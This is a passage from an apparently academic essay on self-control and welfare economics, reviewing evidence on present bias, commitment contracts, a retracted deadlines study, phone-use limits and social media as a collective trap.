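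Enke and colleagues also tested whether these errors appear when there is no delay. Participants valued, for example, $50 in twelve months and an immediate payment of "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step takes off 4%. The shrunken payment has a correct value, about $31, but people made the same kind of errors. Their apparent impatience fell with the number of steps, 86% as steeply as it fell with the length of a real delay. Fitting the present-bias model to the answers about shrunken payments gave a β of 0.85, even though those payments were immediate. Answers to the two tasks were correlated (0.34).

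In another test, participants said after each decision how certain they were of their valuation, and they answered some questions twice. Among decisions where people were certain and consistent, the hyperbolic pattern was only 10% as strong as among the rest. Finally, Enke and colleagues made the task harder by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions, so that $40 became (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12, with 25 seconds to answer. People became less certain, and their choices became more hyperbolic.

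Enke and colleagues acknowledge a limit to these tests. Some of their questions compared money today with money in four months, and then money in four months with money in eight. Both waits are four months, so poor sensitivity to the length of a wait can't explain a difference between the answers. People were still a little more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, by about three to four percentage points a year, and this difference was unrelated to how uncertain they were. In the version with shrinking payments, the difference went the other way. Complexity therefore explains much of how people's impatience about money varies with the length of the wait, but not the extra appeal of having something now. That appeal is what matters for unwanted desires, and it is small in these data.

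Other economists dispute parts of the method. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, report experiments with over 4,000 people, mostly about lotteries. They argue that low confidence is a poor sign of a mistake, since people often feel unsure because they don't know whether they will win or because the options are nearly equal. They also found that people's behaviour in a "mirror" task resembled their behaviour with real lotteries, but most of this resemblance disappeared when they properly understood that the mirror task involved no risk.

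Enke and Graeber (2026) report a follow-up with 206 people in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. Among those who said they felt unsure mainly because the outcome was unknown, 74% said that this made them unsure which choice was best, which is what the question was meant to measure. Enke and Graeber concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether low confidence implies a mistake. They defend the conclusion about discounting by arguing that it rests on four separate kinds of evidence, only one of which is confidence.

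The defence seems right, because Bernheim and colleagues tested lotteries rather than delays, and their criticism of confidence ratings doesn't undermine the finding that harder sums make people look more impatient. But it would be rash to explain the snack and grocery results the same way. Choosing between an apple and a Mars bar doesn't require calculating compound interest, and Enke and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to choices about consumption.

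### Which choice should count

When someone's preference reverses for reasons other than a mistake in arithmetic, most economists who study self-control side with the earlier choice. Under this *long-run criterion*, a policy is good for a person if it gives them what they would choose in advance, and any different choice in the moment is an error. In the worked example, declining the treat is right by this standard because the true comparison is 6 against 10, as the person sees on every day except one.

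Counting days is a weak argument, though, because it gives the most weight to days on which the person can't enjoy the treat. On all the earlier days the treat is far off, and on the day after, the pleasure is over and only the bad effects remain. The person approves of the treat only on the day they get to eat it.

A better argument is that people choose more calmly in advance and can consider all the consequences at once, which is part of what reflective endorsement requires. But a calm person may also be badly informed. Read and van Leeuwen cite experiments in which people who were not yet curious or aroused underestimated how strongly they would feel later. Someone who has just had lunch may order an apple for next Thursday because they can't imagine being hungry, rather than because they have a considered preference for apples. People can also make advance choices in a heated state,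 as hungry shoppers do. Sadoff and colleagues use the long-run criterion as one of their measures, but describe favouring it as simply tradition.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed favoring neither of two conflicting choices without further evidence. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. Sadoff and colleagues illustrate the rule with four foods, a, b, c and d, of which a shopper must take two. In advance the shopper takes a and c, and at the door swaps c for d. The shopper took a both times and b neither time, so a is better than b. The rule doesn't rank c and d, because the shopper chose each over the other once.

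Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is independent evidence that something went wrong, for example if the shopper thought the muffins were sugar-free. Bernheim and colleagues (2026) require strong evidence for this. They think wrongly discarding a good choice is worse than failing to spot a bad one, because it could lead to a policy that overrules what people freely chose. They also doubt any evidence could prove that someone who understood the options perfectly, and picked the best one by their own standards, should have had different standards. If a smoker knows exactly what a cigarette will do to her and lights it anyway, the analyst has no grounds to discard her choice. This cautious position therefore gives no answer in the cases where people most want one.

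Sadoff and colleagues used the foods that a customer never swapped to judge whether the swaps made that customer worse off. From those foods, they estimated how much the customer cared about features such as being a fruit or a vegetable, and then used the estimates to score the swapped foods. By this measure, swapping made half of the inconsistent customers worse off. Holding everyone to their advance order would have harmed about 15% of customers if their advance preferences are the right standard, and about 30% if their preferences at delivery are. Holding only the customers whose unswapped choices counted against their swaps to their advance order would have harmed between 0.2% and 7%. The method's weak point is its assumption that people's tastes carry over from one food to another, since someone who reliably prefers carrots to cake may still love crisps.

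The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a correct answer. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent, and good reasoning alone wouldn't determine its preferences. Someone with perfect information, attention and self-control might still prefer whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They would have made no error of logic, and there may be no fact about which they "really" prefer. In the worked example, 6 against 10 is the true comparison only if we have already decided that β is a defect and not part of how the person values things.

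Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their choices are consistent. The grocery customers should be able to order fruit and then swap it, and they are responsible for both decisions. This approach works well for a customer who likes to keep their options open, but badly for the unwilling addict, who would gladly have fewer opportunities. An economist doesn't need to posit an inner agent on the addict's behalf, because the addict has already said which desire he wants to lose.

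His case suggests a way to make progress without assuming that the earlier choice is the real one. A person's first-order preference can reverse while their second-order wish stays the same. If a customer accepts the crisps at the door but says they would rather not want them, the customer objects to the desire even when it is strongest, so crediting the wish doesn't require giving the calm moment special authority. If the customer says instead that last week's order was silly, the wish has reversed along with the choice. The experimenters recorded only what people took, so their data fit both customers equally well.

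## Commitment devices and what demand for them shows

Commitment devices seem to provide evidence of how people regard their own later choices, which the grocery experiment does not. If Ruth gives her cigarettes to a neighbour on Sunday and tells him not to return them before Friday, even if she begs on Wednesday, she has made clear which of her choices she wants to count. Phone apps that limit screen time, gamblers' self-exclusion schemes and psychiatric patients' advance instructions work similarly. Many economists treat demand for such arrangements as the strongest evidence that people foresee a temptation and object to it.

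### Why anyone would pay for fewer options

The treat from the present-bias model, with its pleasure of 6 and later cost of 10, illustrates the reasoning. A week ahead, a person with a β of 0.5 values eating it at

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.

If she is sophisticated, she should accept any cost below 2 to put the treat out of reach. Someone with a β of 1 has no reason to pay because she would decline the treat anyway, and a naive person sees no need to pay because she wrongly expects to decline it. If the treat were worth 12, the person would want to eat it even when deciding well in advance, and would object if anyone removed it. So in this model, people gain from a restriction only if they would otherwise act against their present wishes, and they pay for it only if they expect to act that way.

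In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) use the term "commitment contract" only for contracts that remove options or impose penalties with no financial upside. This excludes an ordinary gym membership, for example, because someone with perfect self-control might buy one to save money. They found 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts.

The present-bias model leaves out people who expect to resist a temptation but would still prefer not to face it, because resisting is unpleasant. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to find them. The temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. Participants first said whether they would rather have access to the story, and a random mechanism then gave access to some who had preferred not to have it. If these participants resisted the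 story, as they had expected to, then changing their behaviour wasn't their reason for wanting the restriction. Their attitude is closer to a wish to be rid of a desire than anything in the present-bias model.

### Savings, smoking, work and drinking

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in the Philippines with a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Of 710 bank clients offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted. Most of them also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had a key, although the box was easy to break. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about 80% of the average balance before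 the experiment. Another group received the same encouragement to save but no offer of the account, so that the account's effect could be separated from that of the sales visit.

Ashraf and her co-authors also tested whether preference reversals predicted who opened the account. They asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27% were more patient when both payments were far away. Women in this group were more likely to open the account, but for men the link was not statistically significant. Answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who opened an account, though Ashraf and her colleagues had called ice cream an ideal candidate for temptation.

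People may also want such an account for reasons unrelated to their own desires. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out that it can keep money away from a spouse or from relatives who expect help. Their own experiment on smoking, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, is therefore a cleaner test. The same Philippine bank approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a contract. A smoker who signed paid at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account and could add to it for six months, usually through a collector who visited weekly. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if the smoker passed and gave it to charity otherwise.

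Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos over six months, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Giné and colleagues then tested everyone they could find at twelve months, with little warning and no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third. This is a large effect for such a cheap programme, but 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The paper discloses that Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

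Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered data-entry workers commitment contracts that let them set an output target, with a penalty for missing it. Carrera and colleagues report that workers who showed signs of time inconsistency were more likely to choose these contracts, but only after they had faced the choice repeatedly. The workers' early choices apparently included many mistakes.

In a study of drinking among cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, Schilbach (2019) offered them a choice between guaranteed money and money they would get only if a breath test showed they were sober. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports that 49% chose the conditional payment when it cost them nothing in expected pay, and 32% still chose it when the guaranteed payment was larger. Those who chose it passed the test 63% of the time. The continued demand is impressive because other demand for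 commitment is much more sensitive to price. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's laboratory experiment on tedious work, 59% of participants accepted a free commitment, although only 33% had shown present bias, and demand fell sharply once the commitment had a small price.

But a drinker may pay to be sober so that he can keep his job, without wanting to lose the desire to drink, just as Ruth locked up her cigarettes for the half-marathon.

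### The retracted study of deadlines

For more than twenty years, the best-known study in this field was by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002). They reported that, to avoid procrastinating, people set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these deadlines helped, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. One experiment used the grades of 99 participants in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the other, 60 people proofread three documents over three weeks, with either evenly spaced deadlines, deadlines they set themselves, or a single deadline at the end.

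In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (July 2026), Hyndman and Bisin reported that they had repeated the proofreading experiment and found that the deadlines made almost no difference to performance. Hyndman also had the original data, which Ariely had sent him in 2006. He and Bisin passed it to the researchers who write the blog Data Colada.

In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) reported several patterns in the proofreading data that they could not explain innocently. People with evenly spaced deadlines had made an average of 136 corrections, compared with 71 for people with one final deadline. The gap is 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the average height difference between men and women. Of the 20 people with one final deadline, 18 had made the same number of corrections in each of the three documents as someone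 whose ID number was exactly ten away. Only 12% of people's estimates of the minutes they had spent on each document were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication.

*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), by the same researchers, examined the course grades. In the section with evenly spaced deadlines, every final grade was a simple average of its components. In the section where students set their own deadlines, 13 of 49 grades differed from this average, and 12 of the differences favoured the claim that students did better if they spread their deadlines out. Without the 13 changes, students who spread out their own deadlines did worse than those with imposed, evenly spaced ones. A 2001 draft contained a statistical result that matched the unaltered grades, so someone must have changed the grades after the authors first submitted the original paper.

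*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026) reports that Ariely said the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, had asked for the retraction in July.

In his response, Wertenbroch accepts that much or all of the data is false, but separates the claim that deadlines improve performance from the claim that people want them. He notes that participants in the replication still asked for costly deadlines, and cites six other studies in which people accepted commitment. Three are the experiments on savings, smoking and data entry. The others concern online gaming, Kenyan farmers who buy fertiliser early, and American employees who agree in advance to save part of future pay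 rises.

The distinction is right, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Giné and colleagues point out that the American employees could leave the savings plan by filling in one form, so the plan did not bind them. They add that people may commit to a future investment such as fertiliser to protect their cash from relatives. The six studies establish that people in many settings accept commitment, but they show much less about why.

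### Gym members who committed to go more and to go less

The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment by Carrera and colleagues with 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. The members had averaged about seven visits in the previous four weeks. They answered a series of questions online, knowing that the researchers might carry out any one of their answers. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment is never larger, so a member should choose it only to put pressure on their later self.

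Sixty-four percent of members took the contract for at least 8 visits, 49% took the one for at least 12, and 32% took the one for at least 16. When Carrera and colleagues randomly gave some members the 12-visit incentive, attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who had not.

Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts to go *less*, such as $80 only for going 11 times or fewer, and between 27% and 34% of gym members accepted these, depending on the limit. This casts doubt on the conclusion most earlier researchers would have drawn from the demand for contracts to go more, that many members know they have a self-control problem. Exercise takes effort now and brings benefits later, so present bias gives nobody a reason to commit to less of it. A few members may have felt that they exercised too much, but that can't explain why nearly half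 of those who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less at the same threshold. They gave up a guaranteed $80 for $80 that depended on going at least 12 times, and also for $80 that depended on going at most 11 times.

Carrera and colleagues attribute this mainly to *noisy valuation*, meaning that people make random errors when they judge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them. Such errors don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. Suppose that 5% of people really want a contract and that everyone answers wrongly 10% of the time. The share who accept is then

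0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14,

nearly three times the true demand, because far more people can err by accepting than by refusing. Some members may also simply like saying yes to an offer, or assume that a researcher wouldn't offer something worthless.

Carrera and colleagues found that, at all three thresholds, members who committed to going to the gym more were also more likely to commit to going less. This is the pattern to expect if errors were the main cause, since the people most prone to them would accept both contracts. If members accepted contracts only for reasons of self-control, those who committed to going more should have been the least likely to commit to going less.

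They also tested simpler explanations. Careless answers don't account for the result, since only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed any check lowered acceptance of the "less" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members don't seem to have misread "fewer" as "more" either, because those who expected to go often were more likely to take a contract to go more and less likely to take one to go less. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits accepted the "less" contracts almost as often as everyone else, so the contracts didn't appeal only to people who would have met the limit anyway.

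Some of the demand may still be genuine. At the 12-visit threshold, about a quarter of all members took the contract to go more and refused the contract to go less. But when Carrera and colleagues separately measured how much members valued changing their own behaviour, they found no sign that these people valued it more. Excluding people who gave contradictory answers is therefore not enough to identify those who want help with self-control.

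### Whether awareness increases demand

Without any reward, gym members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. If people sign commitment contracts because they know their own weakness, reminding them of it should make them more eager to sign.

Carrera and colleagues tested this by giving a random half of the members information before the questions. In the more effective version, members looked at a graph of their own past visits, estimated their weekly average, and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. The information made their forecasts more realistic but reduced demand for contracts to visit more often. Members who overestimated their attendance the most were also more likely to sign. This is probably because people sign partly out of confidence that they will reach the target, and the information made them less confident.

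The researchers also estimated how present-biased the members were and how present-biased they believed themselves to be. They used forecasts, actual attendance and what members would pay for rewards, and left the contracts out. The actual β was 0.55 on average, and the β that members expected of themselves was 0.84. Members therefore foresaw only about a third of their bias:

(1 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.36.

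The information lowered the expected β from 0.86 to 0.78 but left the estimate of the actual β almost unchanged, which we would expect if the information affected people's beliefs and not their self-control. This makes the model more credible. People who took the contracts had an expected and actual β only slightly below the average member's. An AI system that treated signing as evidence of an unwanted desire to skip the gym would have learned very little about which members had one.

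### People who choose contracts that harm them

Partial awareness can be worse than none. Suppose that the person tempted by the treat can agree to a penalty p, due the day after she eats it. With a β of 0.5, she will decline the treat only if

0.5 × (10 + p) > 6,

so the penalty must exceed 2. But suppose she believes that her β is 0.58. She then expects to give in without a penalty (0.58 × 10 = 5.8) and to hold out with a penalty of 1 (0.58 × 11 = 6.38). She signs up for the penalty of 1. When the treat arrives, the later costs weigh only 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 with her, so she eats it and pays the penalty too. A fully naive person would have eaten the treat but paid nothing extra.

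John surveyed 913 low-income people in the Philippines, helped them make a savings plan, and offered half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits. Clients chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they defaulted. Of the people offered the account, 27% accepted. By the date of their savings goal, the group that received the offer had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group, which had saved 27 pesos.

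That average includes both the 45% of clients who completed their plan and the 55% who defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the client opened the account, so most defaulters had saved almost nothing. Clients probably chose penalties too weak to keep them saving. John argues that bad luck can't explain the early defaults, because illness and lost wages would have interrupted plans at all stages. Among people with the same level of time inconsistency, those who seemed most aware of it were less likely to open an account, but those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

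A quarter of the people in John's study could instead open an account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. A larger share wanted this account (42%), perhaps because they didn't have to do anything more after opening it. Of those who opened one, 79% never made another deposit.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym contracts also left the people who took them worse off, by the equivalent of $7.91 on average for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. These figures already include the benefit of the extra exercise, at the value people place on it when planning ahead. The losses arise because 35% of those who took up a contract missed their target, and each miss would cost $80. A subsidy of $1.90 per visit for every member would have raised average attendance as much as offering the 12-visit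 contract did, with larger health benefits and less effort.

People who break a commitment aren't always worse off for having made it, though. Giné and colleagues suggest that some smokers may have used the contract to make a serious attempt to quit, which makes later success more likely even if the attempt fails. Smokers who failed had also risked much less (an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed), and several said they had cut down. A lost deposit is therefore weak evidence that a smoker wasn't serious about quitting.

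### Committing to the unhealthy snack

People who commit to a choice in advance don't always pick the virtuous option. Favara, Mihaylova and Sanchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, let participants in a long-running study in Peru choose a snack to eat after a blood test the next day. They could lock in a healthy or an unhealthy snack, or wait and choose on the spot. Of the participants, 68.5% wanted to lock in their choice, and some of them locked in the unhealthy snack. Explaining what commitment is for had no significant effect on how many wanted it.

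The researchers then gave a random group of participants the opposite of what they had asked for. When made to choose on the spot, people who had locked in a healthy snack ate healthy snacks less often, while those who had locked in an unhealthy one were more likely to eat something healthy. Favara and colleagues conclude that commitment devices need careful targeting.

The unhealthy commitments are hard to interpret. Some people may have expected to feel a last-minute duty to choose the healthy snack and wanted to resist that virtuous impulse. Others may just have liked having the matter settled. The direction of the switches doesn't help much, because anyone who had locked in a healthy snack and then changed their mind could only switch to an unhealthy one, and vice versa. A system that treated every commitment as a wish to eat healthily would have misread these people.

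### Why people who want help may refuse commitment

Refusals of commitment devices are just as hard to interpret. Laibson (2015) argued that people who understand their own self-control problems should often turn commitment down, because it also stops them from adapting when circumstances change. Carrera and colleagues generalised his argument.

Suppose a trip to the gym gives a member $8 in later benefits, and the effort on any given day is equally likely to cost her anything from $0 to $10. Looking ahead, she wants to go whenever the effort costs less than $8, which is 80% of days. She knows that her β is 0.8, so she expects to go only when it costs less than 0.8 × $8 = $6.40, which is 64% of days.

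A commitment could help her on the remaining 16% of days, when she ought to go but won't. The average effort on those days is $7.20, so each extra trip gains her 80 cents, which works out at

0.16 × 0.80 ≈ $0.13 per day.

But a penalty strong enough to get her there every time would also force her to go on the 20% of days when she has flu or a deadline and the effort exceeds $8. Those trips lose her $1 each on average, or

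0.20 × 1 = $0.20 per day.

She is better off without the contract. A weaker penalty wouldn't help either, because she would still skip some days and have to pay it. So she refuses every commitment on offer, even though she knows she will skip the gym on days when she should go and wishes she wouldn't. If her β were 0.5, the possible gain would be 80 cents a day, and she would accept a strong enough contract. People with mild self-control problems and unpredictable lives will therefore usually decline commitment contracts.

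Giné and colleagues' experiment shows that many smokers who want to quit still decline a commitment contract. Among the 698 who declined, 72% had said that they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 16% that they wanted to stop now. Few can have declined because they were happy to smoke for the rest of their lives. They may have distrusted the bank, needed the cash, or doubted that they could pass the test.

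Sadoff and colleagues thought that customers who swapped their groceries declined to commit because they were unaware of their problem. John's results suggest that other people decline because they are very aware of their problem and can see the contract is too weak. Ruth might refuse a contract for either reason, or because she doesn't mind smoking, and no one could tell which from her refusal alone.

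### Better measures

Carrera and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no offer with a measure they call the *behaviour change premium*. If someone expects to go to the gym about 10 times, raising the reward by $1 per visit is worth about $10 to them. If they would pay more than that, the extra is the premium, and it must be what they would pay for the reward's effect on their own behaviour.

In symbols, let w(p) be the most that a person would pay for a reward of $p per visit, and a(p) the number of visits they expect to make with it. If the reward rises by $d, the premium is

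[w(p + d) − w(p)] / d − [a(p + d) + a(p)] / 2.

For example, a member might expect to make 10 visits if paid $2 per visit and 11 if paid $3. If she has no wish to influence her own behavior, she should pay about $10.50 for the increase from $2 to $3. If she would pay $12, her premium is $1.50.

The gym members' premium averaged $1.20 for each extra dollar of reward. They expected each dollar to add 0.67 visits, so they valued each additional future visit at about $1.78, beyond the money they would earn. This figure excludes the increase from no reward to $1, where the premium was suspiciously large and might reflect a liking for any offer.

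The premium has two advantages over demand for contracts. It can be negative as well as positive, so random errors tend to cancel out in the average. It also rose, as it should, from $0.66 to about $2.02 when people were given information about themselves that reduced their demand for contracts.

The premium is reliable only as a measure of groups. A third of the individual estimates were negative, which Carrera and colleagues attribute mostly to errors, and a member's premium at one level of reward was only weakly correlated with their premium at another (0.17). The method can therefore show that gym members as a group want to go more often than they expect to, but it can't reliably identify which members do, and a system that serves individual users would need to know that. Like demand for contracts, the premium reflects a wish to change behaviour, which need not include a wish to lose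 a desire.

For individuals, the most promising approach is to repeat the offer after people have experienced it. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's data-entry workers chose more sensibly with practice, and Schilbach also observed repeated choices. At the end of her study, John asked clients whether they wanted to order the same account again, and she interprets their answers as further evidence that many had opened the first one by mistake.

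Even without new experience, people may answer differently when asked again or in another way. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, planned to have 200 people evaluate seven menus of meals twice, by ranking them, putting a price on them and choosing between pairs. They had not posted results when they last updated the study's registration in August 2025.

A smoker who loses her deposit and declines a second contract may have stopped wanting to quit, or she may have learned that 50 pesos is not enough to stop her from smoking. Offering her a choice of larger and smaller deposits, and asking why she chose as she did, would help show which is true.

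## Social media use that people say they do not want

Limits on phone use allow a better test than the gym contract, which was unfamiliar and offered to members only once. People can change or drop their phone limits from day to day, while software records how long they spend on each app. Many people also feel torn about their phones. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which sessions people will regret, reports that Reinecke and Hofmann found that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other goals. But like the figures from the diary studies, this one measures only goal conflict.

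### Paying people to use less and letting them set limits

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. They spent a combined average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which the researchers count as social media. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%.

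The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, so that some people received both, some received one and some received neither. The *bonus* paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Everyone offered the bonus had a reason to cut down while it lasted, whether or not they had a self-control problem, so their use afterwards is more informative. If people still used their phones less once the payments had stopped, the earlier reduction must itself have lowered their later use.

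The *limit* treatment gave people a tool to set a daily maximum for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people could extend a limit once they reached it, usually after waiting up to 20 minutes. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, so the tool's effect should measure the gap between how much people plan to use their phones and how much they do.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People who had received it still used the six apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as *habit formation*, meaning that using something now increases later demand for it. If so, cutting down for a while may weaken the desire itself. But they acknowledge other explanations, for example that people's online connections had lapsed.

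Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on their predictions. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and could have made the money easier to earn by cutting down early. They cut down early by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. So people may knowingly strengthen a habit, and their failure to cut down doesn't show that they are content with it.

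The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps on the same phone, which they had been less likely to limit. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps on the phone.

### How 22 minutes became 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, about twice the reduction they observed. The estimate comes from a model in which an hour on the apps seems more valuable in the moment than it did in advance. They call the difference temptation and assume that the limits remove all of it.

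In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A financial incentive of $2.50 an hour had cut it by 56 minutes, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour should have the same effect as the limits. That amount is the study's estimate of how strong the temptation is.

The next step is to add the effect of habit. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, they estimate that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period leads to another 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Over all later periods this adds up to about 0.49. The extra minutes strengthen the habit in their turn, so removing temptation for good would reduce use by

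24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153.

The projected doubling of the effect, from a measured 16% to 31%, therefore depends on habits responding to limits as they did to payments. The experiment provides some evidence against this. If habits were weakening, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and prices.

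Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. People often extended their limits, so the tool probably didn't remove all temptation, and most of the 19 alternative calculations in the paper gave a larger effect. The model also ignores that one person's use may increase other people's. On the other hand, the surveys asked participants what limits they would like and encouraged them to set them, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The participants were also volunteers, studied early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread.

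Finally, the estimate relies on the long-run criterion, since it counts any use beyond what people would choose in advance as a self-control problem.

People also differ widely from the average. In a June 2026 brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 60 minutes for 32% and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Nobody can observe how much a particular person would have used their phone without temptation. The researchers inferred this spread from how strict people's limits were, so it also depends on the model. Still, it suggests that cutting everyone's use by a third would be far too much for some people and too little for others.

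### Whether a free limit shows an unwanted desire

Of the people who received the tool, 89% at some point set a limit that would have reduced their use of at least one app on at least one day before the experiment. In the last three weeks, when the surveys had stopped, 78% still had such a limit. These figures are high for a commitment device, but they can include limits that would have had little effect, and setting one was free. Many people apparently set limits because a survey prompted them to and they saw no harm in it. Before the tool was offered, only 23% of participants had said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and only 5% already used an app to restrict their phone use.

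Their willingness to pay for the tool is more informative. Participants chose between keeping it for another three weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. On average they turned down $4.20 to keep it. About 58% gave up at least some money, and 20% gave up more than $10. The choices had real consequences for only about one participant in 500, which may have made it easier to overstate the tool's value. But people who valued the tool more also tended to score higher on the addiction questions and to want to cut their use by more. The gym contracts showed no such pattern, so random error is a less plausible explanation here.

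This is fairly convincing evidence that many participants wanted help to use their phones less. As with other commitment devices, it is weaker evidence that they wanted to be rid of a desire. The $4.20 comes to only 20 cents a day, less than one would expect from someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Most participants also said that their phones made their lives better, while 19% said worse. The limits slightly improved these ratings, so some people seem to have wanted to use their phones less even though they were glad to have them.

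Participants set limits that would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but they often extended them. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait before an extension began, and are now analysing the results. They reason that temptation may fade within minutes, and that if it does, a two-minute wait will bring people's decisions closer to those they would have made in advance. Someone who still wants the extension after the wait may have set too strict a limit that morning.

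### Social media as a collective trap

People may also wish a product did not exist because of how it affects life around them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They put the question to 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the summer of 2023, under three different conditions.

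| What would happen | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves after other participating students have been offered money to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

When no money was involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own. The Instagram averages are less clear-cut than they look, because the median user still wanted to be paid $10 to accept a shutdown for everyone.

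The sums are consistent once we take into account that being the only person without an account is unpleasant. Suppose that a campus without TikTok has a value of 0 for the average user. She would pay $24 to get there, so the present situation is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, which comes to

−24 − 55 = −$79.

Some people keep a social media account although they would prefer that nobody had one. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, and stress that people with perfect self-control can be caught in one. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. They also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

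This wish is easy to mistake for a second-order desire, but it concerns what other people do. The student's ranking is

nobody uses it ≻ everyone uses it ≻ everyone but me uses it.

All three are states of the world, not desires of hers. Similarly, if Ruth's colleagues share all the office gossip on smoking breaks, she may wish the whole office would quit without minding her own craving while they still smoke. But the unwilling addict would want to lose his craving whatever the people around him did. The TikTok users wanted $39 to leave even after the other students had been offered money to go, which suggests that many of them still liked using the app and mainly minded that everyone else used it.

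This difference matters for a system that learns from such wishes. If a student says she wishes TikTok did not exist and the system hides it from her alone, she ends up worse off, going from −$24 to −$79.

The two problems can occur together. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their brief that each problem makes the other worse, because one person's excessive use makes it harder for others to stay away, who then form habits of their own.

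The evidence for the trap has some weaknesses. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, but no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching it at 45% on average, so they did not treat the question as purely hypothetical. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Those who declined probably value the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who declined still said they preferred a world without Instagram.

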